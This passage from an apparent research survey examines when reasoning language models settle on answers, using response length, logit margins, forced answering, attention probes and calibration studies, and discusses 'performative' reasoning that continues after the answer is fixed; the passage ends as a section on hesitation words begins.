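People and models could find the same problems hard but respond to the difficulty differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) separates difficulty registration, which is spending more time or tokens on harder problems, from deliberation allocation, which is how a person or model distributes further work after running into difficulty. The correlations described so far concern registration. To study allocation, Wang reanalysed data released by de Varda and colleagues, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

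Hard problems take longer and produce more mistakes. Unless the problem is held constant, wrong answers can look slow even if nobody spends longer on a problem when they get it wrong. The table converts the estimates from the separate analyses of people and models into percentages.

| Task | People: successful attempts compared with failed ones | Models: successful attempts compared with failed ones |
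|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive judgements | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The claim that models write more when they are wrong, while people spend less time, is best supported on the visual puzzles, where the contrast was clear. The intuitive judgements showed the same contrast, but the human result could be due to chance. On relational reasoning the contrast disappeared, because models also wrote more when they were right. A pooled analysis of the relational problems given to both people and models did find that models wrote more when they were wrong, but each model made only five to eight errors on those problems.

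The data also contain only one answer from each model to each problem. The model percentages compare different models on the same puzzle, after adjusting for how much each usually writes. They don't show that a given model would write more on runs where it fails than on runs where it succeeds.

People's recorded actions on the visual puzzles help to explain the human pattern. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people seem to have given up early while others kept working and still failed. Accounting for the number of changes halved the estimated link between time and success. The models' failed chains of thought on these puzzles contained more hesitation markers than successful ones of similar length, and on the relational problems they contained more repetition.

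Han-yu Wang interprets the difference using a rule for when further thought is worthwhile:

value of continuing = E[V(next state) − V(current state)] − κ

V is the expected value of stopping and giving the best answer available, and κ is the penalty for taking one more step. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, the current best answer has a .60 chance of being correct, and the penalty is .01. If another step is expected to raise the chance to .63, continuing is worth .02. If it is expected to raise the chance only to .605, continuing is worth −.005, so stopping is better. A person who expects little progress will therefore give up. A model may continue because its estimate of the progress is too high, or because training rewarded features of long answers regardless of whether they made the answer more likely to be correct. In the second case, a reward of .01 for the extra text would raise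 the value of continuing from −.005 to .005.

The opposite patterns do not mean that only people or only models decide. In the drift diffusion model, differences in caution can produce fast errors and differences in the strength of the evidence can produce slow ones, so the same decision process could produce either pattern. A process that weighs no evidence could also produce either pattern. For example, a program that searches a list until it finds a match takes longest when there is no match.

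Han-yu Wang proposes an experiment that could separate some of these explanations. It would randomly assign different token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and measure how the chance of a correct answer changes. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, long failures could be a side effect of a useful policy. If accuracy levelled off while the chains of thought kept growing, the model would be continuing after further reasoning had stopped helping.

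### Length as a warning sign

Whatever causes it, a tendency to write more before wrong answers could be useful. Someone who sees only the text could treat an unusually long chain of thought as a sign of uncertainty, without access to probabilities or activations. On the intuitive judgements, Han-yu Wang found that the average logarithm of length was between .59 and 1.42 standard deviations higher for wrong answers, depending on the model. If the logarithms follow bell curves with the same spread, this difference d can be converted into the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer chain of thought than a randomly chosen right one:

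AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is between .66 and .84, where .5 is chance. These differences do not hold the problem constant, so part of the signal arises because harder problems produce both longer text and more errors. This does not make length less useful for predicting mistakes, but length may reveal more about the problem than about the particular attempt.

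Other studies also found that correct answers usually took less time or text, with exceptions. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* measured response times in seconds, rather than tokens, on exam questions in oral and maxillofacial surgery. Four of the six systems, including all three that reason at length, responded faster when they were right. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds for right answers and 2.5 for wrong ones. *How AI agents search* examined agents that look up information before answering. Their correct answers usually came with shorter search records, but the differences were generally small and did not appear for every agent. A time or length threshold that works for one system may therefore be useless for another.

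DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more when it was wrong on the relational problems, by 1.41 standard deviations. So response length can carry some information about errors even when a model hasn't been trained to produce long chains of thought.

Reasoning length can signal a likely error without showing that the model chose between answers. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens to multiply two very long numbers and another 5,000 to work out which of two suspects committed a crime. The multiplication may take hundreds of routine steps without the model ever considering a second answer, while the other text may move back and forth between the suspects. That text would be just as long if the model had settled on a suspect early and kept writing.

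The match with human response times therefore supports only the conclusion that reasoning models respond to much of the same difficulty that people do. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the models weigh alternatives, because people also take a long time over long multiplication, which involves no such weighing. A token count also cannot meet the sensitivity test, because it does not show which answer the model favoured at each point in its reasoning.

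## A yes-or-no verdict followed through its logit margin

Unlike the length of a reply, the logit margin shows which of two answers a model favours at each token. Zhang and colleagues tracked it in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions. Most of their questions asked whether the sum of four numbers is even. The prompt required a reply of exactly five lines: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the other two, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". This format delays the verdict by about forty tokens and makes it easy to locate.

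### Locating the commitment point

At each token before the verdict, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to continue immediately with a phrase that gives the answer, such as the complete final line. The log-probability of a phrase y is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

S(y) = Σₜ ln p(yₜ | text so far, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

They then added up the probabilities of all the "yes" phrasings, did the same for "no", and took the difference of the logarithms:

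m = ln Σ exp S(yes phrasings) − ln Σ exp S(no phrasings)

Suppose two "yes" phrasings have probabilities of .002 and .001, and the only "no" phrasing has a probability of .0005. The margin is ln(.003 / .0005), or about 1.8, which gives "yes" a probability of .86 if the model has to choose between the two answers. The remaining .9965 of the probability is on other continuations, such as the next line of the working, so an early margin shows only which answer would be more likely if the model gave its verdict at that point.

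The answer onset is the first token at which a simple text-matching program can read the verdict. As before, the commitment point is the first token at which the margin favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of .88) and after which it stays on that side. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment point to the onset. In this invented reply, the model answers "yes" at token 10:

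| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −2.6 | −2.1 | −0.9 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The margin stays on the "yes" side from token 6 onward, but the commitment point is token 7, where the margin reaches 2. The dip to 1.6 doesn't change the commitment point because the margin stays positive. The lead is 10 − 7 = 3 tokens.

Restarting the reply partway through can't show when the model committed to its verdict. The model used greedy decoding, so the same first five tokens must lead to the same sixth, and so on to the same verdict, even if the model had not yet settled on a verdict at token 5. By this test, the model would appear committed from the first token of every reply. The margin avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of both verdicts, including the one that greedy decoding would never produce.

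### How early the margin settled

Zhang and colleagues also reworded the prompt, replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative", and tried a different task, which asked whether the first two numbers had a greater sum than the other two. The last column of the table comes from a repeat of the experiment with stricter control of the output format.

| Condition | Replies | Correct | Average onset | Average lead | Median lead | Average lead in the repeat |
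|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, original prompt | 96 | 100% | 43 | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 96 | 100% | 54 | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, other verdict words | 96 | 100% | 41 | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 64 | 84% | 37 | 31.1 | 36 (correct replies) | 13.7 |

Raising the threshold to 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1, shortened the leads, but they still averaged between 14 and 21 tokens. Two other Qwen models and GLM-4-9B also had positive leads.

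The model gave ten wrong answers in the comparison task. Just before each verdict, the margin favoured the answer the model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. Eight of the wrong answers met the definition of commitment, on average 18.6 tokens before the onset. The margin therefore follows what the model is going to write, and a settled margin does not guarantee that the answer is true.

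The margin changed sides more often in the wrong replies. It did so 5.5 times on average in the eight that settled and nine times in the two that never settled, compared with 0.7 times on average in the correct replies. This resembles human hesitation over a hard question, but ten errors are too few to establish a pattern. On the even-or-odd questions, the margin changed sides between 2.4 and 6.6 times on average, depending on the condition, even though every answer was correct.

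### What the model had already written

The order of the five lines suggests a less interesting explanation for many of the leads. The total is on the third line, and about nine tokens separate its last digit from the verdict (a line break, "parity = even", another line break and "Verdict:"). The median lead was 10 tokens, so in a typical reply the margin settled at about the moment the total was complete, when the model only had to tell whether its last digit was even. The lead would then mostly measure how many tokens the template puts between the total and the verdict. Adding two more required lines after the total would lengthen the lead without making the model decide any sooner.

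The repeat makes this explanation more likely. Replies to the original question in the repeat were almost the same length, but the average lead was only 3.5 tokens. If the lines came in the same order, the margin typically settled after the model had written "even" or "odd" and only had to turn that word into "yes" or "no". Zhang and colleagues accept that the length of the lead depends on the template and warn against treating any particular number as a property of the model.

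Some replies to the even-or-odd questions settled much earlier, which is why the average leads for those questions in the main experiment are well above the medians. The model might have worked out the answer before writing its sums, since only the last digits matter, but luck could also produce long leads. The researchers tested a rule that stops as soon as the margin reaches 2 in either direction, provided it has not changed sides over the last three tokens (or as many as there are). On the even-or-odd questions, the rule stopped less than one token into the reply on average, and the answer it picked matched the eventual verdict only 51 or 52 per cent of the time. So the margin was already large before the model had written anything, but it predicted the verdict about as well as a coin toss. If the margin happened to start on the side of the eventual verdict and never crossed over, the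 definition would count the model as committed from the beginning.

In the repeat, the researchers found better rules by tuning a stopping rule for each condition on some of the replies. When tested on the rest, these rules predicted the verdict 90 to 100 per cent of the time. For the even-or-odd questions, they made no prediction until at least 65 per cent of the reply was complete, by which time the model had written much of its working.

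In the comparison task, the simple rule stopped just as early but matched the eventual verdict 95 per cent of the time, and in most correct replies the margin had settled by about the first token. The model may have compared the sums while reading the question and written out the working afterwards. However, a general bias towards one answer would produce the same result if most verdicts were that answer. Swapping the two pairs of numbers would distinguish these explanations. The swap reverses the correct answer whenever the sums differ, so an initial margin that reflects the numbers should change sign too.

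*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a verdict can depend on the preceding text. The researchers had Qwen3 models reason about multiple-choice questions or about whether a message was safe, then replaced the reasoning with text from another question that supported a different answer. Qwen3-4B switched to the answer in the replacement text 97 per cent of the time on the multiple-choice questions and 92 per cent of the time on the safety judgements, and still gave its answers with almost complete confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude, as Xu does, that the final token only extracts a conclusion from the reasoning.

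A similar edit would clarify the even-or-odd result. Once the margin has settled, an experimenter could change the total from 22 to 23 and let the model continue. If the margin follows the changed digit, the early commitment was little more than a reading of the text. If it still favors the original answer, the model must be relying on something else, such as the earlier sums or a verdict already present in its activations.

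### Other phrasings, other prompts and steering

The margin also depends on which phrases the researchers count. In the repeat, Zhang and colleagues compared margins for full phrases with margins for the answer words alone. The two correlated at .99 or higher, but they gave different leading answers at 11 per cent of the tokens tested with the reworded prompt and at 8 per cent with "affirmative" and "negative". The choice of phrases matters most when the margin is near zero, because a small difference can then change which answer is ahead.

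Counting several phrasings is still safer than relying on one. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, between 16 and 47 per cent of hallucinations by instruction-trained Qwen and Llama models occurred when the correct answer already had substantial probability, spread over different wordings. A margin based on a single wording would miss much of that probability. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that accuracy shifted by as much as 11 per cent depending only on whether the space before a multiple-choice letter was part of the prompt or part of the letter's token.

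Probes could recover the margin from the model's activations, with correlations of .93 to .96 when the training and test replies used the same even-or-odd prompt. The correlation was only .44 when a probe was trained on the other two versions of the prompt and tested on the reworded one. A probe trained on all three versions worked well on each, so the information is available under every prompt, but the model represents it somewhat differently across them. A simple rescaling did not fix the mismatch.

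A probe might also succeed by detecting the model's position in the template, since margins tend to grow towards the end. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to compress the activations into two sets of eight numbers, one meant to capture the margin and the other the position. On the original prompt, the first set predicted the margin with a correlation of .94 and the second with .72, so position evidently explains much of the margin, but not all of it.

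The researchers tested for a causal role by pushing the activations at layer 24 in the direction that a probe associated with one answer, but this had little effect. At the greatest strength they tried, the margin moved the intended way at 68 per cent of tokens, but only by 0.115 on average, compared with a typical distance from zero of 2.58. The favoured answer changed at 1.6 per cent of tokens, and no written verdict changed. Steering has flipped choices in other experiments, such as the one on tool calls, so the method can work. Here the total may have limited its effect, because the model can read it again from the text even if the activations at one token are changed. The commitment point in this experiment is precisely defined, but nobody has shown that the state it marks produces the verdict.

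### Is a margin of 2 really 88 per cent confidence?

A margin of 2 gives one answer a probability of .88, but the answer will be correct 88 per cent of the time only if that probability is calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. The early margins on the even-or-odd questions were badly calibrated. The margins that the simple stopping rule relied on implied a confidence of at least 88 per cent, but the rule agreed with the final verdicts only 51 or 52 per cent of the time. Because every final verdict was correct, that was also the rule's accuracy.

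Researchers usually summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives half its answers with a confidence of .6 and gets 60 per cent of them right. It gives the other half with a confidence of .95 and gets 75 per cent right. The gaps are 0 and .20, so the calibration error is .10.

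Language models tend to be well calibrated after learning to predict text and less so after further training as assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares both versions of six models on multiple-choice questions. The further training raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 68 to 73 per cent, but it also raised its calibration error from .04 to .24. The average error across the six models rose from .06 to .22. Most of the increase came from the training itself, and a little came from the chat format. The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented it as the user's. This may be relevant to the even-or-odd questions, where the model judges each verdict in the middle of its own reply.

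The two kinds of training reward different probabilities. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 questions, and "yes" is the correct answer to 70 of them. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "yes". Training on text minimises the average of the negative log-probability of the correct answer:

−.7 ln q − .3 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = .7, which is perfectly calibrated. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers maximises

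.7q + .3(1 − q) = .3 + .4q

which is greatest at q = 1. The model then does best by always saying "yes" with complete certainty, even though it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a general result of this kind. When they trained Qwen3-8B with such rewards, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about .88 to above .98, and its overconfidence increased.

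*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to answers with the same meaning but different wording. In more than 650 tests, models trained only on text were usually well calibrated when they answered directly, whereas assistant models were often overconfident. On mathematics, writing a chain of thought could worsen the calibration of either kind. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated only if it can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. It often cannot do this when the answer depends on working it has not yet written. The early margins on the even-or-odd questions are consistent with this explanation.

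*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) has the closest match to Zhang and colleagues' measure. Kumar and colleagues asked 12 assistant models, including a version of Qwen3-4B, whether one variable directly causes another, and grouped the different ways of writing each answer, "yes" or "no". The resulting confidence was often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement between answers to differently worded prompts seemed a better guide to whether an answer was right, although the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

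Calibration varies between assistant models. In *Mind the Gap*, the calibration error was about .04 for Llama 3.1 8B and .20 for Gemma 3 4B, so the same margin can be much more reliable in one model than in another. Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for them in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none.

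## When the answer settles during long reasoning

In the even-or-odd replies, the answer came after about forty tokens, at a position fixed by the prompt. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering and consider several answers along the way. To find out when such a model settles on one, researchers either interrupt its reasoning or examine its activations as it writes.

### Getting an answer early

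In forced answering, the experimenter cuts off a finished chain of thought partway through, adds the usual end-of-reasoning marker and the first words of an answer, and has the model continue. For a multiple-choice question, the added words can stop just before the letter, so that a softmax over only the four letters' logits gives a probability for each option. Repeating this after every sentence or paragraph produces a series of answers, and the commitment point is where the answers stop changing.

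An attention probe leaves the text alone and predicts the model's final answer from its activations. Whereas an ordinary probe uses the activations at one token, an attention probe uses every token so far, gives each a weight, and makes its prediction from the weighted average. A simple version works like this:

αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

p = softmax(V Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ)

Here hⱼ stands for the activations at token j. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and the matrix V turns the weighted average into a score for each answer. Researchers train the probe on chains of thought cut off at random points, so that it learns to predict the answer at any stage.

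The weighting makes a large difference. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained both kinds of probe on DeepSeek-R1's answers to multiple-choice questions. Averaged over all positions in the text, the ordinary probe predicted the final answer 32 per cent of the time and the attention probe 88 per cent. An attention probe trained on random labels was right 28 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The answer therefore seems readable only at a minority of tokens.

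### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b: attention probes, forced answers, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the chain of thought so far and either named the answer the first model seemed to be heading for or declined to name one. It was told not to solve the question itself.

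The easier questions came from MMLU, a test of 57 subjects that relies mostly on recall. On these, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor needed much more of the text. The harder questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics. There, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

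To measure this, they compared how fast the accuracy of each method rose:

gap = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose that on easy questions the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85 to 95 per cent over the chain of thought, while the monitor's rises from 45 to 95 per cent. If position in the text runs from 0 to 1, the slopes are .10 and .50, and the gap between them is .40. If both accuracies rise steadily from 35 to 85 per cent on hard questions, the gap is 0. The researchers smoothed the real curves, calculated the gap between slopes at every 5 per cent of the text and averaged the results.

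| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | .417 | .505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | .012 | .010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | .435 | .334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | .227 | .185 |

The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but less clear for gpt-oss-120b. Its gap on GPQA was still about half as large as on MMLU, so its text lagged behind on hard questions too. The probes were less accurate on GPQA, partly because the researchers had trained them only on MMLU, and a less accurate probe could make an answer seem to emerge later. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave almost the same results.

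The gap can be near zero even if the model has the answer before the text reveals it. The measure compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would still score zero. Some of the monitor's delay also came from its instructions, which were to decline rather than guess too early.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show differences that the averages hide. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe had already given one answer a probability of more than 90 per cent before the reasoning began, and that probability stayed steady throughout. Another question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer climbed to 90 per cent. Then, in the 38th paragraph, the model identified the difference between the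 versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The probe's very high confidence did not mean that the model had settled on an answer.

Answers tended to be readable earlier in larger models. Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The probe for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance on MMLU and improved mainly in the second half of the text. Probes for the 7B, 14B and 32B models started out better and performed similarly to one another. But answers are not always readable early. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Halfway through the written reasoning, their probe predicted the final answer no better than chance (.181, where chance was .180), and just before the line that gave the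 answer it reached only .569. The probe used activations at a single token, which had also worked poorly on DeepSeek-R1. Han and colleagues warn that a probe may detect the word a model is about to write instead of its final answer.

If a probe can read the answer early, a developer could stop the model there without generating the remaining text. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95 per cent confidence on MMLU saved 68 per cent of the tokens, and a threshold of 80 per cent on GPQA saved half. Both kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA, with similar accuracy.) So even on the questions where the reasoning looked most genuine, much of it came after the probe could predict the answer well.

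### A jump within one sentence

An average over hundreds of questions can rise smoothly even if each individual answer appears suddenly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) therefore followed each chain of thought separately. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA, and forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning.

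They recorded both the answer and the model's confidence in it, and sorted the sentences into three stages using a threshold halfway between the confidence without any reasoning, p₀, and the confidence after all of it, pₙ:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

At or below the threshold, the model has no guess. Above it, the model has a temporary guess if the forced answer differs from the eventual one, and a final guess if the two match. In this invented example, the threshold is .2 + ½(1 − .2) = .6:

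| Sentences read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 12 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Confidence | .20 | .30 | .70 | .40 | .95 | .90 | 1.00 |
| Stage | none | none | temporary | none | final | final | final |

The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most. Here it is the fourth, which raises it by .55. The next largest rise is .40, so the ratio between them is about 1.4. In 3,119 chains of thought by gpt-oss-20b, the median ratio was 4.6. Some sentence must always bring the largest rise, even if confidence grows gradually, but a gradual process would produce a ratio much closer to 1. This is good evidence that one sentence usually makes most of the difference, though the researchers report the ratio only for this model. (The paper's main text defines confidence as the probability of the most likely answer, while an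 appendix treats it as the probability of the eventual answer's first token. Under the first definition, a large jump could also be a jump to a temporary guess.)

The boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the text in Gemma 4, depending on the task, and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it does not affect the decision, even where the model appears to recheck its work.

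To test this, researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to the 2025 AIME by up to 5 in either direction, then forced the model to answer. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, the model still gave its original answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they changed the same share after it. When they changed half of the numbers, these figures fell to 27 and 72 per cent.

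The comparison is biased towards finding that the later text matters less, however. When the researchers changed numbers after the boundary, the model still had access to the intact solution before it. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they also deleted everything that followed, including any place where the model might have restated the answer or corrected a mistake. Changing half of the later numbers still altered the answer in 28 per cent of runs, so the later text has some effect on the answer.

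The temporary guesses are more relevant to deciding because they are rival answers rather than rival wordings. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b gave these guesses an average probability of .69. Chains of thought with at least one guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. The same guesses also tended to recur when the model attempted a problem again. The median overlap between two attempts, measured as the number of guesses they shared divided by the number of different guesses in either, was .71. If one attempt passed through 12 and 18 and another through 12, 18 and 30, the overlap would be 2/3. Random slips would be unlikely to repeat this often, so the model seems to tend to produce particular wrong answers before it reaches its final one. This is some of the best evidence so far for the alternatives test, although a sequence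 of guesses doesn't show that the model compared them.

The study excludes chains of thought where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. It also excludes chains in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, since a model about to write 420 could otherwise appear confident in 49. This last rule affected about 9 per cent of chains overall but 57 per cent of Gemma 4's on the AIME. The results therefore describe problems on which reasoning clearly helped, and give little indication of how often it does.

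Scalena and colleagues also trained attention probes to recognise the three stages, using one set of mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, stopping gpt-oss-20b as soon as the probe detected a final guess cut the text by 39 per cent and kept 89 per cent of the accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row cut the text by 26 per cent and kept 98 per cent of the accuracy. Results on other tasks were mixed. On logic puzzles, stopping early cut the text by only 6 per cent, yet accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent.

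### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues left out every question a model could answer correctly without reasoning. This removed most of the easy cases in which Boppana and colleagues had found the answer readable from the start, so difficulty could affect their results less. The model also mattered in Boppana and colleagues' study, where the gap on the same GPQA questions was .012 for DeepSeek-R1 and .227 for gpt-oss-120b.

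Where the boundary falls also depends on how much a model writes after reaching it. Suppose two models both settle after 300 tokens. If one stops after another 100 tokens and the other checks its work for another 1,700, the boundary falls at 75 per cent of the first model's text and 15 per cent of the second's. Gemma 4 may therefore differ from gpt-oss-20b in how long it continues after settling rather than in how quickly it settles.

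In a broader comparison, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning on four kinds of task and recorded when the answer last changed. On average, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32 per cent of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. The token figure apparently covers only questions on which the answer changed, since the whole chain of thought would count for the others.

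Many changes lasted for only a sentence or two, so the researchers also analysed a smoothed series, in which a new answer counts only after it has lasted for a set number of sentences. If the forced answers are C, C, B, C, D, D, D, there are three changes. If a new answer has to appear twice in a row to count, there is only one, from C to D. Smoothing removes noise, but it may also remove a real reconsideration that the model quickly rejected. The table includes every change, but the 32 per cent figure apparently does not.

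| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed, gpt-oss-20b | Text after last change, Qwen3-4B | Text after last change, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% | 56% | 36% | 47% |
| Numerical answers | 19% | 10% | 43% | 40% |
| Search queries | 54% | 75% | 65% | 19% |
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 87% | 41% | 53% |

Whether the answer changed depended mostly on the task. Both models usually chose a tool at once but had to work out numerical answers, so the headline average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. In a test of early stopping, cutting off almost all of Qwen3-4B's reasoning reduced its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on numerical ones. The title's claim that models decide early therefore fits numerical questions poorly.

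The share of text after the last change shows no such pattern, and it also varies within a single model. For gpt-oss-20b on numerical questions, it was 40 per cent at high reasoning effort, the setting shown in the table, and 25 per cent at medium effort. A difference between two model families in where the last change falls could therefore come partly from their settings.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, support the view that the task matters more. They used the logit lens to estimate when the correct answer became likely inside nine models and compared this with when it first appeared in the text. The two agreed at 62 per cent of steps on average. Average agreement differed greatly between seven sets of questions, but not significantly between the four main models. Those models still differed widely on particular tasks. On one broad test of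 knowledge, agreement was .90 for Llama 3.1 8B and .13 for Gemma 3 27B. A reasonable reading of all four studies is that the task largely determines whether a model has anything left to work out, while the model and its settings affect how much it writes once it has finished.

An answer that settles early can also be wrong. Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer never changed on 39 per cent of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy was 5 per cent. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports that, in a third of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on questions about pictures, a wrong option was leading by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead until the end.

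### Stopped is not the same as settled

A forced answer shows what a model would say if stopped, which may differ from what it has settled on. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the words used to force an answer may push the model to commit. A model may give a forced answer before it has settled on one, or may have settled on an answer that the forced answer doesn't show.

Sometimes the outcome is settled before the model can state it. When a model that multiplies reliably writes that it will multiply 23 by 47, it will almost certainly reach 1,081, so the answer entropy is already close to zero. But the model may be unable to give the answer until it has done the working, and forced answering would place the commitment point at the end of that working. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14B model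 trained on R1's output. They avoided this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning 100 times from each sentence, and compared the results with 100 forced answers at each sentence. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had a larger effect on the answers the model eventually reached.

In other cases the forced answer stops changing before the model has settled. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 387 questions, most of them school mathematics problems that the model often got wrong. He waited until four forced answers in a row agreed, which typically took about 540 tokens, and then tried different continuations from that point. The agreed answer was correct 39.5 per cent of the time. The model was correct 49.4 per cent of the time when he ended its reasoning and let it write a normal reply, and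 53.2 per cent of the time when he let it go on reasoning. The first two methods stopped the reasoning at the same token, so the 10-point difference comes from how the experimenter asked for the answer.

Some definitions of commitment don't require the answer to stay the same. *Drop the Act* (2026) places the commitment point at the first step where a forced answer is correct. If 24 is the correct answer in the invented example above, the commitment point is the first sentence, even though the model's confidence there is only .30 and its next guess is 18. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures separately whether the model can give the correct answer at some point and whether the answer then remains correct at every later point tested.

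Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, express the difference as two probabilities measured at the same point t:

value of stopping = πₜ − Φₜ

πₜ is the probability that the forced answer is correct, and Φₜ is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. Suppose two chains of thought each have a .5 chance of ending correctly, but a forced answer would be right with probability .75 in one and .25 in the other. Stopping gains .25 in the first and loses .25 in the second, although a perfect forecast of the final result would be the same for both. The attention probes in the study by Boppana and colleagues predict where the model will end up, while forced answers show where it is now. In the 14B and 32B models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, possibly because they followed whatever calculation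 the model was in the middle of.

Zhou and colleagues measured both quantities in a 1.5B model trained on R1's output. They chose 379 points at which a forced answer was correct and had the model continue from each four times. The model lost the correct answer in only 3.6 per cent of continuations, and it never lost it at 348 of the points. So a correct forced answer usually predicts the final one, at least on these mathematics problems. Many of the agreed answers in Vitenko's experiment, however, were wrong, and further reasoning could still correct them.

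At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model had made an error and giving a wrong number as the correct answer. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it was correct 32 per cent of the time and repeated this false hint 64 per cent of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, its final answer was correct 94 per cent of the time, about as often as without the hint. The model usually followed the unsupported hint when forced to answer, but its final answer depended on what it could work out for itself.

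Later reasoning can thus protect an answer from a mistake, even if it changes nothing when there is no mistake. This matters for the claim that text after the boundary has no effect on the answer, because Scalena and colleagues forced an answer immediately after corrupting the numbers, so the model had no chance to catch the errors. A stronger test would corrupt the numbers before the boundary, then let the model keep reasoning to see whether it finds the errors.

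## Hesitation words such as "wait" and "maybe"

Language models learn words such as "wait" and "maybe" from text that people wrote, so it helps to know what hesitation reveals about people.

### What follows "um"

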